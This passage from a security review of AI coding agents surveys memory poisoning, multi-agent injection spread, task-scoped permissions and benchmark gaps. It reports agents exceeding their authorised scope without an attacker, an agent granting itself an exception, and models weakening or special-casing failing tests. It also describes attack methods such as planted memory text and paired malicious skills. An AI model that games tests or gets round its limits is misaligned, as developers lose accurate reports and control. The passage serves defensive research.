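Copies can build up inside memory too. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) planted one text in simulated office work and traced it through five memory systems. With texts optimised for the attack, agents carried out the attacker's goal in 9% of later tasks when using Graphiti and 46% when using Letta. Graphiti stored the text every time, but its searches often didn't return it because they return extracted facts instead of full records. In A-MEM, about 63% of the later searches that returned planted content returned at least one copy or rewording that the agent had made since.

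Yang and colleagues also tested the attack when memory already held about 48 harmless conversations. These conversations weakened the attack on all five systems and stopped it on Letta, so tests with an empty memory may overstate the risk to long-standing users.

Jha and colleagues say that current defences filter memory only when the agent writes it, and that no mechanism supports later integrity checks or rollback. A prototype by Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, goes part of the way:

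1. It signs each entry and adds it to a log that would reveal tampering.
2. It records which older entries influenced each new one, and estimates how strongly.
3. If a chain of strong influences leads back to an outside source, it treats the new entry as untrusted.
4. It refuses sensitive actions that rest on an untrusted entry.

Signatures alone would fail here, because an agent that summarises a planted text signs the summary as its own work. The estimates in the second step are the weak point. In one simulation, the strength of the K-th link in a chain was:

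w_K = 0.9 × 0.7^(K−1)

The fourth link has a strength of about 0.31 and the fifth about 0.22, so a threshold of 0.3 would catch planted text after four rounds of summarising but miss it after five. A lower threshold would catch longer chains, but would probably also mark more harmless notes as untrusted. The prototype stopped all three attacks in its main test, but the attacks were scripted and didn't adapt, and the test didn't use a live model.

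Repairing a poisoned memory is harder still. *memorywire* (2026) describes a test that plants 30 bad entries and scores a repair on how much poison it removes, how much useful memory it keeps, and whether the poison returns. Doing nothing and wiping everything both score zero. Detectors that look for suspicious content scored 0.036 out of 1, because the planted entries read like plausible facts. Repairs based on records of each entry's origin worked best, although the same team designed the memory format and the test.

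According to *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a rollback should also cover summaries, search indexes, skills, permissions, cached plans and anything the agent has already sent out. Even then, it repairs only what somebody has traced, so some effects may remain. Git can restore an old version of an instruction file, but it can't identify the code and notes an agent produced under that file's influence. A convincing solution would start from a bad note discovered weeks late, find everything that came from it, and leave the good notes intact.

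### Harmless steps that combine into harm

In the GitHub leak, an authorised read and an authorised pull request together exposed private data. Harmful combinations like this are common even without such a clever attack. *SABER* (2026), which tests coding agents in project workspaces, reports that a series of individually plausible actions caused harm in an average of 21.0% of runs, ranging from 5.7% to 37.6% across models.

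*SEAM* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer through its screen, defines the problem exactly. Let I be the user's instruction and o₁ to oₙ be what the agent sees as it works:

- harm(I) = false
- harm(oᵢ) = false for every i
- harm(I, o₁, …, oₙ) = true

By this definition, a check that looks at one item at a time can't find the harm, however accurate it is.

Vetting skills poses the same difficulty. *Runaway Reaction* (2026) describes attacks that pair skills a marketplace has approved separately. Together, the skills do harm without exceeding the permissions the user has granted. Checking 1,000 skills one at a time takes 1,000 checks, but checking every pair takes 499,500. In *Stealth Apart, Harm Together* (2026), the attacker makes a small, harmless-looking edit to each of several skills, and the edits do damage only when the skills run together.

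A chain can also begin with a model's mistake. Models sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist, and Jha and colleagues cite average rates of at least 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source ones. If an attacker registers a name that models often invent, an agent may install the package and run the attacker's code. Jha and colleagues found no study of how often invented names lead agents to run such code.

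One remedy is to monitor the whole sequence of calls. *SciTrace* (2026) did this for agents that assist with scientific research, and caught 78.8% of the unsafe sequences in which another monitor had approved every call. Coding agents may be harder to monitor, because developers have many ordinary reasons to read a credential and then open a network connection. Information-flow control can catch a chain that carries private data to the wrong reader. It can catch a chain that ends in deletion or a bad installation only if someone has already marked that last step as consequential.

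*SEAM* pairs each harmful task with a benign one that has the same workflow but one fact changed so that the action is safe. This exposes monitors that refuse almost everything. A good monitor for coding agents would stop the harmful task before the irreversible step and let the benign one finish, including on chains its developers had never seen.

### How does an attack spread between agents?

Some systems divide a programming job among agents that plan, code, review and test. Jha and colleagues point out that these agents treat one another's output as trusted input. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which 94.4% of agents were vulnerable to prompt injection and all were vulnerable to attacks that exploited their trust in other agents. These figures are percentages of agents, not of attempted attacks, and are at least a year old. In an experiment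 by Fu and colleagues, a harmful instruction passed through five agents in a row.

Malicious instructions are hard to stop from spreading between agents because agents can reword them. A compromised planning agent can restate a planted instruction as an ordinary task, so the coding agent receives a seemingly reasonable request from an agent it is supposed to obey. Signed messages prove which agent sent the request but not what prompted it. Researchers have tried tagging messages with their source and analysing communication patterns to isolate compromised agents. Jha and colleagues say that orchestration software still often loses track of where an instruction came from when agents pass it on.

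A supervising agent may not help much if it uses the same model as the agents it supervises, because it is likely to share their blind spots. Jha and colleagues also cite a study in which misleading pull request descriptions led AI reviewers to approve malicious changes. Their suggestions include monitors that don't use a language model and reviewers based on different models.

Other attacks make agents delegate tasks endlessly until they use up the available computing resources. Ordinary code can limit how deeply agents delegate, for how long and at what cost, and Jha and colleagues want developers to treat these limits as security controls. Such limits would contain a loop, but a harmful instruction can do its damage within a few messages.

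Testing each agent alone also gives little information about how far an attack would spread. Suppose every compromised agent passes work to three others, and the malicious instruction compromises half of them. Each compromised agent then compromises 1.5 more on average, so the attack grows. If the instruction compromises only a quarter, the average is 0.75 and the attack tends to die out. Agents that share a model may all fail on the same text, so the actual spread could vary much more than these averages suggest. A useful test would be to compromise one agent and count how many others are compromised as a result.

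### Permissions for one task

An agent that holds a developer's full credentials can change how the company releases software, even if the developer only asked it to fix a failing test. Jha and colleagues propose deriving permissions from the task and giving the agent a short-lived credential for each operation.

The difficulty is that nobody knows what a task needs until the agent has investigated it. The same failing test could have several causes:

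| Cause of the failure | What the fix requires | A reasonable rule |
|---|---|---|
| A bug in the tested function | Editing the source code | Allow from the start |
| An outdated package | Changing the dependency list and downloading a new version | Allow from an approved registry, and show the change |
| A wrong setting in the release pipeline | Editing the pipeline | Stop and report the cause |

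Letting the agent edit the pipeline from the start adds unnecessary risk to most tasks, but the agent needs that permission to finish the third repair without help.

A model could propose an agent's permissions from the developer's request alone, before reading any untrusted text, and ordinary code could then enforce them. Planted text couldn't influence this choice, although the model might still misread the request. Later requests for wider access are harder to judge, because by then the agent has read untrusted text and an attacker may have supplied its reason for asking. Jha and colleagues therefore want an agent's authority to depend on where an instruction came from as well as on the permissions the agent holds.

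The developer's own request can also be too broad. A hurried developer may ask an agent to make the pipeline pass, and the agent can do this by switching off the tests. One safeguard is a separate checker that rejects any change that breaks a declared rule, such as a ban on removing security scans. The developer would then need an accountable way to get an exception.

Existing tools for enforcing such policies need rules for each task, and researchers have tested them on few coding workflows. A proper evaluation on real repositories would measure how often the derived permissions exceeded what the finished fix needed and how often they were too narrow to complete the fix. Both measures are needed because a system could score perfectly on one of them by granting either no permissions or all of them.

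### What do current tests miss?

AgentDojo includes 629 security tests, but Gadgil and colleagues note that it treats each attack as confined to a single task. The memory experiments show that a test limited to one session can greatly understate an attack's danger. When Huang, Zhang and Jia ran Claude Code with the model Qwen3-Max, private data leaked in 6.4% of the sessions in which the planted text arrived, but the stored rule caused a leak 70.0% of the time in tests of later sessions.

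Some models also score as safer because they use tools less often. *Mind the GAP* (2026) measured how often six models avoided every forbidden tool call, and the rates ranged from 21% to 80%. But Claude made no tool calls in 74% of the interactions, compared with 7% for DeepSeek. Among interactions with at least one tool call, the range narrowed to between 11% and 24%, so much of the apparent difference in safety came from how often the models used tools.

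Jha and colleagues call for a shared benchmark based on realistic repository tasks, with build pipelines and cloud services. It would cover both accidents and attacks, and include adaptive attackers and chains that span several files. It would report each autonomy level separately, so that nobody assumes a defence tested on a suggestion tool also works for an unattended agent.

Kolluri and colleagues' measures of completed tasks and human approvals could supply the autonomy half of such a benchmark. For each autonomy level, the results would need to show four things together:

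- the share of ordinary tasks completed;
- the number of human approvals needed;
- the share of attacks that succeed within a stated number of adaptive attempts;
- the harm that appears in later sessions.

This would be expensive to maintain, because attackers adapt to particular products and each model update can change how a product behaves. A fixed public set of attacks would be cheaper but would soon go out of date, especially if vendors trained their models on it.

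### What if nobody is attacking?

In 2026 several organisations disclosed that agents had gone beyond their authorised scope without an outside attacker steering them. OpenAI and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published reports in August, and Anthropic disclosed incidents in July and August. These incidents show that a security boundary has to withstand the agent's own problem-solving as well as hostile text. The main ones arose in cybersecurity evaluations, so they don't show how often ordinary coding agents exceed their scope.

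An outsider usually has to plant text and hope that it works. An agent inside the boundary sees each error message, can immediately try something else, and often holds valid credentials. It can cause trouble even without a harmful goal, because it may treat a security limit as another obstacle to finishing the job, like a missing package.

Several defences are much less useful in this situation. A scan for planted instructions has nothing to find. Integrity labels may remain "trusted", because only the developer's request and the team's own files influenced the agent. A permission classifier can still compare an action with the request, but this works poorly when the request is ambiguous. Sandboxes and narrow credentials remain the most effective, because they work the same way whatever led to the action.

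An agent can overreach without leaving its sandbox. Jha and colleagues cite evidence that frontier models often change or special-case tests that they can't pass honestly. An agent that weakens a failing test to make it pass has stayed inside the project and used only permitted tools, but it hasn't done what the developer wanted. Protecting the test file would prevent this shortcut, but it would also stop the agent from correcting a test that is wrong.

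Testers could evaluate a boundary against this problem by giving agents tasks that they can't finish within their authorised scope. The agent should stop and explain what it lacks. Testers should count failed attempts to get around the boundary as well as successful ones, since a more capable model might succeed. The agent should also have no way to grant itself an exception, which Cursor's agent did in the EMBRACE test.

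### Who is expected to act?

Vendors could start on some of this work now. Jha and colleagues consider better benchmarks, checks before package installation and limits on delegation to be engineering problems that known methods can address. They think task-based permissions, and labels that stay attached to text after a model rewords it, need fundamental research as well as engineering.

Official and industry guidance for vendors is mostly voluntary. OWASP, a non-profit foundation known for its lists of common software risks, published a Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. Under its principle of least agency, an agent should have no more autonomy than its task requires. Gadgil and colleagues note that the list includes memory poisoning as a separate risk but provides no method for testing whether an attack persists across sessions.

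The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary risk-management profile for generative AI. In October 2025, Chhabra and colleagues described its adaptation to autonomous agents as unfinished. In the UK, David C's article for the National Cyber Security Centre recommends deterministic limits on what a system can do, but following this advice is also voluntary.

Customers can require suppliers by contract to meet widely used security standards such as ISO/IEC 27001 or SOC 2. Jha and colleagues point out that these standards generally assume that people write, review and approve changes. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act imposes legal security obligations on software makers, however they developed the product. But when an agent works at L4 or L5, it is unclear who is responsible for a flaw that no person has examined. Regulators and standards bodies have yet to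 agree on liability or on what evidence an audit should require.
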